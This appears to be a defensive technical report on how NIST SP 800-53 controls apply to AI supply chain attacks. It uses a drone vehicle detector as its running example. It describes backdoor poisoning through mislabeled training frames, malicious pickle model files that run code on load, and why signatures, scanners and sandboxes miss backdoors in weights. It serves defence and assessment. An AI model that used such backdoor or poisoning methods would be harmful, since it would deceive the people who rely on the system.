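All of this guidance is in the discussion accompanying each control, and none of it changes a requirement. NIST proposes a value for a blank only in RA-5, where it recommends scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. However, NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlays can modify controls and fill in the blanks, so a finished overlay could specify that SI-7 covers training data, labels and weights.

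None of the 11 controls has NIST's codes for backdoor poisoning, the attack in the orange tarpaulin example. CM-4 has only the code for evasion, in which an attacker fools a finished model with a specially made input. NIST presents the 11 controls as examples of the level of detail it intends, so later drafts may add the missing codes.

Those drafts are late. NIST planned to release the overview volume and the predictive AI overlay for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 June. It planned to finish all five volumes in 2027 if it had the resources. NIST's project page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline but no draft overlay.

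### Why the lists differ

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. DoD uses "model poisoning" for adding records to a training set, changing labels, and altering the learning process or the model itself. Kressel and colleagues give data poisoning its own row, although their description of model poisoning also mentions changes to training data. NIST's taxonomy has separate codes for data poisoning and model poisoning. A program can't safely match the documents by threat name, because the same name covers different attacks.

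The documents also serve different purposes. SAFE-AI is meant to help assessors plan their questions, so it lists controls that need extra attention when a system contains AI. DoD wanted to help programs through the whole lifecycle, so its lists are long and include many ordinary security controls. NIST assumes that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline. That may explain why its outline omits SR-3, which is in every baseline and is SAFE-AI's only control against model poisoning. It can't be the full explanation, because SR-11 is also in every baseline and NIST lists it as a candidate.

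Other differences look accidental, since SAFE-AI's account of the threats gives no clear reason for them. SAFE-AI leaves CM-4 out of its 100 controls, while DoD marks it for models and NIST has drafted guidance for it. Yet SAFE-AI says change management is critically important for third-party models because the effects of a revised model may not be obvious. It also recommends continual testing but leaves out SA-11, the control for testing by developers.

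All three lists are based on expert judgement, and none of the documents reports an experiment in which a listed control stopped a poisoning attack. Agreement between MITRE and DoD is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be, because both relied on ATLAS.

### The controls that no baseline includes

SAFE-AI's summary shows which baselines in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contain each of the 100 controls that Kressel and colleagues recommend. It lists 15 in none of the baselines and another seven only in the high baseline, so a moderate-impact system would start without 22 of the recommended controls.

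The table covers the controls that matter most for poisoning and provenance. The entries for CM-2, CM-3 and CM-4 come from NIST's baseline tables, and the others match SAFE-AI's summary.

| Control | What it requires | NIST baselines |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2 | A documented configuration for the system | Low, moderate, high |
| CM-3 | Review and approval of changes | Moderate, high |
| CM-4 | Analysis of changes before making them | Low, moderate, high |
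| CM-14 | Valid signatures before installation | None |
| SI-7 | Detection of unauthorized changes | Moderate, high |
| SI-10 | Checks that inputs are valid | Moderate, high |
| SR-3 | A process for fixing supply chain weaknesses | Low, moderate, high |
| SR-4 | Provenance records for systems, components and data | None |
| SR-9 | A program of protection against tampering | High |
| SR-11 | Measures against counterfeit components | Low, moderate, high |

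Suppose a civilian agency runs its own version of the vehicle detector at moderate impact and implements the full baseline. It reviews its suppliers, approves changes and monitors its files for tampering. But nothing in the baseline specifically requires it to keep a provenance record for the base weights or the labelled frames, and it can install unsigned weights. An assessor working through the security plan will find no failure, because the plan doesn't include SR-4 or CM-14.

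The agency can add both controls when it tailors the baseline, and it should do so before labelling begins. If it waits until an assessor or authorizing official asks where the labels came from, the contractor may no longer be able to say who drew which box. (CM-14 was formerly CM-5(3), so an older security plan may already include the requirement under that number.)

The military version of the detector needs a separate check against the baselines in CNSSI 1253, which differ from NIST's. The tables in DoD's guide are only suggestions, so they don't replace that check.

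### The 2026 supply chain guidance from NSA and its allies

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) links most of its risks to NIST's attack taxonomy but doesn't assign SP 800-53 controls, so a federal program would have to do that itself. The Centre issued the guidance in October 2025, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from six other countries co-signed a revision in March 2026. The agencies advise organizations to require an AI bill of materials (a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and suppliers that make up an AI system), to quarantine and test outside data before using it, and to keep a registry of approved model versions. For higher-risk uses, they suggest training several models on different data and investigating when one behaves differently from the others.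 They also recommend checking data and models with checksums, hashes and digital signatures, but warn that these verify a file only against its source and can't reveal changes made before publication. Citing earlier joint guidance and other research, they report that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but they don't describe an incident.

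## What do hashes and signatures on weights and datasets prove?

A valid digital signature on weights proves that the holder of a particular key signed those exact files and that nobody has changed them since. If an intruder swaps the vehicle detector's weights on the ground-station server, checking the signature will reveal the swap. The signature will still be valid if a labeller poisoned the training data, because the program will have signed weights that already contained the backdoor.

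### How hashes and signatures work

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash, digest or fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single bit gives a completely different one. An attacker who wants a different file with the same hash has no known method much faster than trying about 2²⁵⁶ files. If the attacker can choose both files, finding a matching pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still far more than any computer can make.

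A hash helps only if the attacker can't replace it along with the file. If the program keeps the hash in a text file next to the weights, an intruder who can overwrite one can overwrite the other. A digital signature solves this with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who needs to check signatures:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

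valid or invalid = Verify(public key, hash of the file, signature)

An intruder who swaps a file can compute a new hash for it but can't produce a matching signature without the private key. The person checking the signature still has to know whose public key it is. They can learn this from a certificate, which is a signed statement from a trusted authority that a key belongs to a named person, organization or machine.

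### What the controls require of a weights file

The table covers the controls that apply to hashes and signatures. For SI-7, it follows the current text on the *System and Information Integrity (SI)* page from FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies.

| Control | What it requires | For the detector's weights |
|---|---|---|
| SI-7 | Detect unauthorized changes to the listed software, firmware and information, and take specified actions | List the weights and their configuration files |
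| SI-7(1) | Check integrity at startup or at other specified times | Check whenever the detector loads weights |
| SI-7(5) | Respond automatically to a violation | Refuse to load the weights |
| SI-7(6) | Use cryptography to detect changes | Use hashes or signatures |
| SI-7(15) | Use cryptography to authenticate the listed software or firmware before installation | Check who signed each month's weights |
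| CM-14 | Prevent installation of the listed software or firmware without a signature from an approved certificate | Block unsigned weights |
| SC-12 | Manage cryptographic keys | Decide who creates, holds and destroys the signing key |
| SC-13 | Specify the cryptography for each use | Name the hash and signature algorithms |
| SR-4(3) | Confirm that a received component is genuine and unaltered | Check the publisher's signature on the base weights |
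| SR-11 | Detect, keep out and report counterfeit components | Catch weights published under a false name |

SI-7 alone allows weak checks. NIST's discussion of the control, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-7* reproduces, mentions parity checks and cyclic redundancy checks alongside cryptographic hashes. SI-7(6) rules out these simpler checks, which detect accidental damage but which an attacker can pass by adjusting a few extra bytes in an altered file.

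A plain hash satisfies SI-7(6), but SI-7(15) also requires evidence of where the file came from. STIG Viewer's *Code Authentication* gives the example of verifying a digital signature against a certificate that the organization recognizes. FedRAMP includes SI-7(15) only in its strictest baseline and does not include SI-7(6) in any baseline.

Whether weights count as software is unclear. NIST lists operating systems, middleware and applications as examples of software, and personal data and security metadata as examples of information. SI-7 covers any information that the organization lists, so it can cover weights. SI-7(15) and CM-14 cover only software and firmware, and a team could argue that a weights file is neither. According to myctrl.tools' *SI-7(15) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, FedRAMP fills the blank in SI-7(15) with "all software and firmware inside the boundary",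 which leaves the question open. The program should therefore name the weights in both SI-7(15) and CM-14.

CM-14 is in none of NIST's baselines, but myctrl.tools' *CM-14 Signed Components* shows it in three of DoD's sets of requirements, for impact levels 4 (high), 5 and 6. The accompanying guidance allows hashes or self-signed certificates where proper signatures are unavailable. This makes the control practical for open-weight models, many of which are unsigned, but also weaker. A hash on the publisher's download page doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the publisher's account, because the attacker can change the hash too.

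### Signing a model that has many files

A model usually consists of several files. The detector might have two files of weights, a configuration file that describes the network, and a list that matches the network's numerical outputs to the labels "car", "truck" and "armoured vehicle". An attacker who edits the list can make the detector report trucks as cars without changing the weights. Signing each file separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone could still combine March's list with April's weights, and every signature would be valid.

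The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a format for signing all of a model's files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that works with any model format and leaves the model unchanged. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, explains the procedure.

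First, the signing tool computes a hash for every file. It can split very large files into pieces and hash them in parallel, because hashing a 500-gigabyte model sequentially would take more than eight minutes at an assumed speed of one gigabyte per second. The tool then lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest, using a standard order and layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest, and signs the manifest once. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how an "envelope" holds the manifest and signature together, and an outer bundle adds what a recipient needs to check them.

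The signer can also record the signature in a public log, as Sigstore, an open-source signing service, does by default. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training job proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into the log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. A proof that the entry is in the log lets recipients check the signature after the certificate has expired.

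The log only makes a rogue insider's false signature visible, and someone at the company has to be watching for it. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents an insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them is therefore slightly too strong. A military program might not want its signing activity in a public log, but Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool that implements the format, also works with a private Sigstore installation.

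Before loading the model, the ground station checks the signature on the manifest, confirms that the signer is the one the operator specified, hashes the files on its own disk and checks that every file's hash matches the manifest. The operator has to specify the signer because Sigstore provides no default. If the operator accepts any valid signature, an attacker can publish a model under a similar name and sign it with their own key.

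Old versions also pass hash and signature checks. If an intruder replaces all of April's files with March's, including the manifest and signature, the hashes still match and the signature is still valid. The ground station therefore needs a separate record of which version is current.

Model hubs began adopting signing in 2025. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March of that year, although a Sigstore post gives July. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. The signing tool's developers still classed version 1.1.1 as alpha software when they released it in October 2025. A program that downloads its base model from a public repository shouldn't assume the publisher has signed it.

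### A swapped file and a poisoned model

Suppose the drone program signs April's detector at the end of training and copies it to the ground station. An intruder then replaces one of the two weights files with a version that ignores trucks under orange tarpaulins. The next time the server loads the detector, it compares these hashes, which are invented and shortened here:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the server |
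|---|---|---|
| First weights file | 4e1b… | 4e1b… |
| Second weights file | 9c70… | d28a… |
| Configuration | 71f3… | 71f3… |
| List of vehicle types | b05d… | b05d… |

The signature on the manifest is valid, so the server can trust the hashes in it. The second weights file doesn't match its hash, so the server refuses to load the model. The signature proves that the program's key signed a set of files with the hashes in the middle column, and the comparison proves that the server holds a different set. Neither shows who changed the file or whether they meant harm, and a failing disk could produce the same mismatch.

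Suppose instead that nobody touches the server, but a labeller has planted the tarpaulin backdoor in April's footage. The training job hashes the finished files, signs the manifest and sends everything to the ground station, where all four hashes match.

Here the signature proves that the program's key signed these exact files and that they haven't changed since. It provides no evidence about the labels, because the attack was over before the job computed the first hash. Even if the intruder and the labeller had produced identical weights, the server would have rejected the intruder's copy and accepted the labeller's.

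Google (2025) says that signing could prevent most of the compromises in its diagram of the model supply chain. This is reasonable for tampering with a finished model. CoSAI says signing completely eliminates the risk that a malicious or compromised distributor alters a model. That is true only if recipients check the signature against the right signer, and signing doesn't protect against the producer's own mistakes. CoSAI also notes that a signature alone doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data.

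A producer can also sign a claim about the model, such as a test score or a description of how it was trained. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it, but the claim may still be false.

### Who holds the key

Anyone who controls the private key can make any file pass signature verification. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication, and says that adding a signed statement at publication is also worthwhile. For the detector, the training job could sign the weights when it finishes, and a release manager could sign them again after testing. Without the first signature, nobody can tell whether the tested weights are the ones that came out of training. The second distinguishes approved models from failed experiments, which the training job also signs.

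An intruder can copy the key if it is stored on an ordinary server. Sigstore can instead use a key held in a dedicated hardware device, which signs data without releasing the key. Someone who takes over the server may still be able to use the device to sign a malicious file, so the program also needs to limit who can request signatures and review what the device has signed. These decisions belong under SC-12.

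In the SolarWinds attack, attackers inserted malicious code while the company was building its software. The company then signed the result itself and sent it to customers in software updates. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak, but it was more like the poisoned detector than a stolen key, and better key storage wouldn't have stopped it.

If the base model has no publisher's signature, the program can sign its own copy on arrival. It can then use that signature to detect later changes to the file, which supports SI-7. This doesn't satisfy the purpose of SR-4(3), because the program's signature doesn't show that the file it received is the one the publisher meant to release.

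### When to check, and what to do if the check fails

A program could fill in the blank in SI-7(1) with "at installation" and never check again. If an intruder changed the weights a week later, the change would go unnoticed. CoSAI recommends checking immediately after download and again just before loading the model from disk into memory. The second check matters more for the detector because its weights stay on the server for a month. The hash covers only the file, so after three weeks of running, a server may have altered weights in memory while the copy on disk still matches.

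The training environment needs checks too. Developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, between stages of training, and different teams may handle different stages. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that a malicious insider could alter stored weights and compromise many later applications without being detected. It recommends signing every checkpoint and verifying it before the next stage begins. For the detector, that means checking the downloaded weights on the day they arrive and again at the start of every retraining job.

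SI-7(5) lets the organization choose the automatic response to an integrity violation. The NIST discussion in *SI-7 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* lists examples such as reversing the changes, halting the system and triggering an audit alert, and it allows different responses for different types of information. An alert alone would leave analysts using a detector that may have been altered. Shutting the detector down is safer, but then anyone who can change one byte of the weights can turn it off. Restarting doesn't help if the server reloads the same bad file.

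A better response is to block the new weights, alert an administrator and load the last approved version from storage the intruder couldn't have reached. SI-14(1) supports this by requiring organizations to refresh components from trusted sources, and NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* gives write-once media and secure offline storage as examples. The analysts should know that they are using an older detector, which may miss vehicles the new one would find.

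### Converting the weights breaks the match

Engineers often change a model's files for legitimate reasons. They may quantize the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, for instance 8 instead of 16, so that the model takes less memory and runs faster. They may also convert the same weights to another file format. Either change alters the hashes, so the publisher's signature no longer matches.

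CoSAI says that whoever converts a model must sign the result as a new model. If the program quantizes the detector to fit on the drone, the program's signature replaces the publisher's. That signature lets anyone confirm who produced the quantized file, but not that it came from the original weights. To show that, the program needs a record that links the two files' hashes. CoSAI treats this kind of chained signature as the second of three levels of maturity, above only signing each model.

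If the conversion software gives identical output every time, an assessor can strengthen the link to the signed original by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. If only the file format changes, the signer could hash the weights themselves instead of the files. Sharif proposes this, along with a separate signed record for quantization, in an individual Internet-Draft, which is not an adopted standard. The Sigstore tool so far supports hashing only files and pieces of files.

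A team that converts models every month would do better to make signing the last step of the conversion job than to turn off the check to avoid false alarms. With the check off, an attacker could hide a swapped file among the expected changes.

### Algorithms for national security systems

Anyone with a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge most of today's digital signatures by working out the private key from the public one. Joint guidance from NSA (2025) and partner agencies recommends quantum-resistant signatures for the datasets used in training and fine-tuning.

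The vehicle detector would probably count as a national security system because it supports military operations. For these systems, NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) specifies SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing and ML-DSA-87 for signatures. It also permits LMS and XMSS, two older quantum-resistant methods, for signing software and firmware. NSA is phasing in the suite over several years, so the program needs to check which deadlines apply to it.

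The available model-signing tools don't fit these rules well. When the key is in a hardware device, Sigstore version 1.1.1 accepts only three types of elliptic-curve key, none of them quantum-resistant. Sharif also specifies elliptic-curve signatures, with SHA-256. The manifest is a list of hashes, so a program could build it with an approved hash function and sign it with separate approved software, but it would lose compatibility with the standard tool. This choice belongs under SC-13, because an assessor who sees only "signed" in the security plan can't tell whether the signature meets the rules.

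### Hashing a dataset

A dataset can have one hash for each file, one for each record, or a tree of hashes. Hashing each file is the simplest method. If all 10,000 of the detector's training frames are in one archive, the program gets a single hash and can quickly tell whether anything has changed. But it can't tell what changed, because the hash would be different whether someone corrected one label or replaced every picture.

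Hashing each record solves that problem. The record should include the frame, its boxes and its vehicle types, because a hash of the frame alone won't change when someone relabels it. The program also has to sign the complete list of hashes. Otherwise an insider could add or delete a record along with its hash, and every record would still match its hash.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, gives the program both a single value to sign and a way to check individual records. With four records whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, and H as the hash function, the tree joins them in pairs:

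root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

Changing any record changes the root. To show that the third record belongs to the signed dataset, the program needs to give an assessor only h₄ and H(h₁, h₂) along with the record, and the assessor can then recompute the root. This takes about 14 hashes for 10,000 records and about 17 for 100,000, instead of the whole list. If two versions of the dataset have different roots, the program can follow the branches that differ until it reaches the changed records. Sharif proposes signing a root that covers every document in a training set.

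These methods detect later changes to labels, but not labels that were false from the start. NSA recommends that the person who makes each revision sign it. Investigators can then find out who changed a label, provided that people don't share keys.

Growing datasets are harder to verify because legitimate additions also change the root. If the detector's set grows from 10,000 frames in March to 12,000 in April, the program has to show that April's tree contains all of March's records unchanged, plus 2,000 that someone approved. NSA recommends an append-only, cryptographically signed database where feasible, but recognizes that organizations may need to delete old material. It also says to store a permanently cropped or resized picture as a new entry and document the changes. The training job should verify the database's certificate at the start of each run and abort if the check fails, so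 that staff can audit the data.

A model that learns from a continuous stream has no complete dataset to check before training starts. The program can hash records as they arrive and sign a root hash for each batch, but it must hold each batch back until someone approves it, or the model may learn from a bad record first. Training software also often crops or flips images as it loads them, so the model trains on versions that the dataset's hashes don't cover. To reproduce those versions, the program has to record the script, its settings and the random seed.

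The hashes also don't show how often training used each record. Developers of language models commonly set the share of training data that comes from each source, and CoSAI gives the example of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who raised the forum share to 50% would change the model without altering any document. CoSAI therefore recommends protecting the mixture settings cryptographically too. For the vehicle detector, the equivalent would be a setting that makes the training job read one contractor's frames ten times as often as the rest.

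## Does malicious code protection work on model files?

Malicious code protection can stop an attacker who hides a program in a model file, but a scanner alone isn't enough. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tested four scanners on 41 malicious models found on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The best scanner caught 93% and the worst 29%. Accepting only file formats that can't contain code is more reliable because it keeps out hidden programs whether or not anyone has noticed them, but it has no effect on a backdoor in the weights.

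### Why loading a model can run code

Developers save a trained model to a file and later load the file to rebuild the model in memory. Many of them use pickle, a module included with Python that can save almost any Python object. Pickle writes instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python runs them when someone loads the file.

Some pickle instructions create simple values, such as a number or a piece of text. Others import a function by name and call it. Legitimate models need this feature, for example to call the function that reads the weights into memory. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that pickle lets a file call nearly any Python function, including those that run operating-system commands. Loading the model is enough to run such a command, even if the victim never uses the model, and the command has all the permissions of the person or service that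 loaded it. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011.

PyTorch, the main framework for building models, saves them with pickle inside a compressed archive. A weights file from a public repository may therefore be a pickle file even if its name doesn't suggest it.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights and a short header that describes their layout. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. Other formats fall between these two. TensorFlow's SavedModel, for instance, stores the model's calculations along with its weights, and researchers have shown that attackers can misuse some permitted operations to leak files or run commands. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that had done so.

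A safetensors file doesn't contain the code that defines the network. That code usually comes from an established library, but some publishers supply their own loading script, which can do as much harm as a malicious pickle file. Language models often come with a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Teams also share containers, which bundle an application with the libraries it needs. CoSAI warns that a compromised Python package could silently modify training data, so malicious code can lead to data poisoning.

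### How common pickle files and malicious uploads are

According to Kellas and colleagues, about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures don't directly measure a decline, because the earlier survey included repositories of any age, but they suggest that the drone program is more likely to encounter pickle files if it chooses an older base model.

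The format is weak evidence of the publisher's intentions. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM all published pickle files in the period that Qin and colleagues studied, and users downloaded the most popular model 7.2 million times a month.

Malicious uploads are rare. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, or about one in 2,600, and none among 40,000 models on two other sites. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 Hugging Face models and found 105 more. They describe only two models in each group as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations.

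One of the four gave its author remote control of any computer that loaded it. The repository was labeled as a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was about 10 kilobytes. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. A reviewer who compared the file's size with its description would have had good reason not to load it.

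### Scanning under SI-3

SI-3 requires malicious code protection where files enter and leave a system. CSF Tools' *SI-3* lists the control in the low, moderate and high baselines, so the drone program's server should already have some form of this protection. NIST's text, reproduced in *SI-3 Malicious Code Protection*, also requires scans of outside files when someone downloads, opens or executes them. The organization chooses whether the protection blocks malicious code, quarantines it or takes some other action.

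This wording does not exclude model files. NIST's discussion, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-3*, mentions malicious code inside compressed or hidden files. But an assessor might find antivirus software running and mark SI-3 as satisfied without checking whether that software can read pickle. Hugging Face runs specialised pickle scanners alongside ordinary antivirus software. The drone program needs a pickle scanner in its training environment, where it first opens the downloaded model, as well as at the ground station.

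Most pickle scanners check the functions a file calls against a list of forbidden or permitted ones. The first column of results in the table below comes from Ali and Case. The other columns come from Qin and colleagues, who tested scanners on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models.

| Scanner | Share of the 41 Hugging Face models caught | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged | Models it could scan |
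|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 79.3% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 0% | 28.7% | 98.3% |
| Fickling | 80% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The rates for missed and flagged models leave out any model the scanner couldn't read. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, therefore has a miss rate of zero even though it failed to scan seven malicious models with unusual packaging. The drone program should reject any file its scanner can't read.

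Results for the same tool can also conflict. Ali and Case report that Fickling caught only 2 of 84 malicious files in an older collection, most of which Qin and colleagues also used. Ali and Case attribute the misses to Fickling's failure to parse PyTorch's archives. An organization can test its own installation on files that researchers have already confirmed as malicious.

Scanners miss malicious models for two main reasons. Their lists of forbidden functions are never complete, so an attacker can choose an unlisted function with the same effect. Machine-learning frameworks can also open some kinds of compressed file that the scanners can't. Longer lists catch more attacks but cause more false alarms, because legitimate models use some of the same functions.

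False alarms affect the vehicle detector directly. Hugging Face's scanner labelled 21 of the files in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe", and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling also flagged all 21, but the researchers inspected the files and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors that would be a natural starting point for finding vehicles in drone footage.

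False alarms greatly outnumber real detections when malicious files are rare. Ali and Case ran the four scanners on 10,000 of the Hugging Face models. The scanners flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious. Someone who sees about 70 false alarms for every real one may start approving files without looking. SI-3 requires organizations to deal with false positives, so the security plan should name the person who reviews them. The drone program downloads few models, so an expert can inspect each one.

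DITTO, the scanner Qin and colleagues built, works out what a pickle file would do without running its risky instructions, then has a language model judge whether that behaviour is legitimate. It caught all 92 malicious models and flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. But with a different language model, GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious models. All 24 were obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message, but changing the language model still requires retesting the scanner.

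### Allowing only safe formats under CM-7(5)

CM-7(5) requires an organization to list the software that may run and to block everything else. It concerns programs rather than file formats, but a pickle file is a list of instructions that a computer carries out, so it can reasonably be treated as software. The drone program can avoid the argument by stating in its security plan that the ground station loads models only from safetensors files. SI-10(5) supports this rule, since it also covers input formats.

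The software that enforces the rule has to check a file's contents, because several formats can share an extension such as ".bin". It also has to check every file that comes with the model. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of recent language models that came with an extra pickle file containing the training settings. Publishers who move to safetensors often keep the old pickle version in the same repository, and a script could load that version by mistake.

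If the chosen base model exists only as a pickle file, the program can convert it to safetensors. Conversion normally requires loading the file, which carries the same risks as loading it anywhere else, so the team should do it on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable. The team then moves only the new file off the machine and erases the machine. The program signs the new file, as it would after any other conversion.

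Teams that must keep using pickle can use a restricted loader instead. PyTorch's version, the default since PyTorch 2.6, permits only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues tested it on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. It blocked every malicious model but also rejected 95 harmless ones, including all 63 YOLO models. In a larger sample of popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one model it couldn't load.

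These failures encourage people to turn the protection off. Kellas and colleagues found that the maintainers of one text-processing library had disabled the restricted loader so that users could load the library's models. A security plan could therefore state that the restricted loader is on when a library has switched it off. An assessor can check by giving the detector's software a harmless test file that calls a function outside the permitted list, which the software should refuse to load if the restriction is working.

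PickleBall, the researchers' own loader, creates a separate list of permitted functions for each library by analysing the library's source code. It also blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. However, it rejected 44 of the 63 YOLO models, mostly because of inconsistent naming in the YOLO software. The researchers warn that an attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to cause harm, although they knew of no such attack.

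Loaders can have flaws of their own. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports several previously unknown vulnerabilities in frameworks that advertise security settings, including some that let a model run arbitrary code. It concludes that the file format can't guarantee safe loading. This warning applies more to formats that store a complete model than to safetensors, which gives an attacker much less to exploit. Even so, the drone program should keep its loading software up to date and limit the damage a flaw could cause.

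### Isolating the loader and testing files in a chamber

SC-39 requires a system to keep its running processes separate. Ordinary operating systems do this by preventing one process from changing another's memory. An assessor could therefore pass SC-39 on a server where a malicious model can read every file its process can access and send the contents over the network.

The program needs tighter limits to contain a malicious model. It could load the detector under an account that has no passwords or keys, can't reach the internet and can write only to the alerts folder. These limits fall mainly under AC-6 (least privilege) and SC-7 (network boundaries). They would also help if an attacker found a flaw in the safetensors loader.

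SC-44 covers detonation chambers, which are isolated environments for opening suspicious material to see what it does. NIST's discussion, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-44*, gives email attachments, untrusted applications and web links as examples. The team can test a downloaded model the same way, by loading it in the chamber, running it on a few images and watching for anything a vehicle detector doesn't need to do, such as starting a command shell or contacting an outside address.

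Ali and Case automated this procedure in a tool called ModelShield, which loads and runs a model while recording its requests to the operating system. It compares these requests with 195 attack patterns and takes about 12 seconds for a typical model. On the 84 malicious and 252 harmless files that Kellas and colleagues had collected, it raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the malicious files.

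Most of the 37 misses were files that did no harm during the test. In 23 cases, the hidden code ran but only did something harmless, such as print a message. Another nine files needed a missing software package or were built for Windows, while the test machine ran Linux. Four contained broken code, and one was not malicious. When the researchers installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught five more.

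The drone program's chamber should therefore have the same operating system and packages as the ground station. It should also run the model after loading it, because 19 of the 41 malicious Hugging Face models did nothing harmful until someone used them. Even then, hidden code could wait for a certain date or input, so a clean result shows only that nothing harmful happened during the test. Ali and Case recommend using scanners as well. ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models that scanners found in the 10,000-model sample.

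SI-3(10) applies after the team has found malicious code. It requires the team to have tools for analysing how the code behaves and to use the results in incident response and repairs. myctrl.tools' *SI-3(10) Malicious Code Protection* lists it for DoD impact levels 5 and 6. If a model in the chamber tried to contact an outside address, for example, the team could search its network logs for that address to find out whether any other computer had loaded the same file.

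### What NIST's outline covers instead

NIST's January 2026 outline for predictive AI doesn't yet give guidance on any of these five controls. Its list of candidates includes SI-3 and SC-39 but not SI-3(10), CM-7(5) or SC-44, although NIST says the list is incomplete.

The outline instead focuses on SI-3(8), an enhancement for detecting unauthorized operating-system commands. NIST advises organizations to check incoming data for system commands, much as they check web forms for database commands. This makes sense for the outline's example of a model that screens job applications, since strangers write the text it reads. But it doesn't address a malicious pickle file, which can take over the computer before the model receives any data.

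SI-3(8) could still help with model files. A file that starts a command shell while loading issues the kind of command that the enhancement is meant to detect. The drone program could apply the enhancement to the account that loads the detector, since that account should never need to start a shell.

### Why a backdoor passes the same checks

Existing controls suit the threat of malicious code in model files because agencies have long dealt with files that contain unwanted programs. A hidden program has to do something an ordinary model doesn't need to, such as read a password file or connect to the attacker. Defenders can list such actions in advance and block them. They can also convert the model to safetensors, which discards the code without anyone having to find it.

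A backdoored detector does nothing that these controls forbid. When it reports "no vehicle" for a truck under an orange tarpaulin, it performs the same kind of arithmetic as when it correctly reports an empty road, so a scanner finds no suspicious function and the test chamber records no unusual request to the operating system. Converting the file to safetensors copies the backdoor exactly, because it is in the weights. Kellas and colleagues exclude backdoors in weights from the threats that PickleBall addresses and leave them to other defences.

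An assessor using MITRE's SAFE-AI will find both threats in one row, "backdoor and malware insertion," with SI-3 among the controls. A clean scan of the detector's files is evidence only about malware, so the authorizing official needs separate evidence about the backdoor.

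## What does an AI bill of materials record, and how does it help an authorizing official?

An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) lists the models, datasets, software and suppliers behind an AI system in a form that other software can search. It helps an authorizing official most after the system is approved. If a widely used model turns out to have a backdoor, the official can search the AI BOMs to find every system built from it. The official can't use an AI BOM to determine whether a dataset is clean, because a poisoned dataset has a name, a version and a hash like any other.

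### The inventory and provenance controls

CM-8 requires an accurate and complete inventory of a system's components, detailed enough for the organization to track them. The organization chooses what to record about each component and how often to review the inventory. All three NIST baselines include CM-8, so the ground station should already have an inventory. But NIST describes components as hardware, software and firmware, and an inventory could list the server and everything on it as one entry. The security plan should therefore require a separate entry for each model, with its version and hash.

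SR-4 requires an organization to document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for the systems, components and associated data it specifies. NIST says provenance includes a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes, and that the record may also cover the people and processes involved. Because SR-4 covers "associated data," it gives the program a stronger basis than CM-8 for including its footage and labels.

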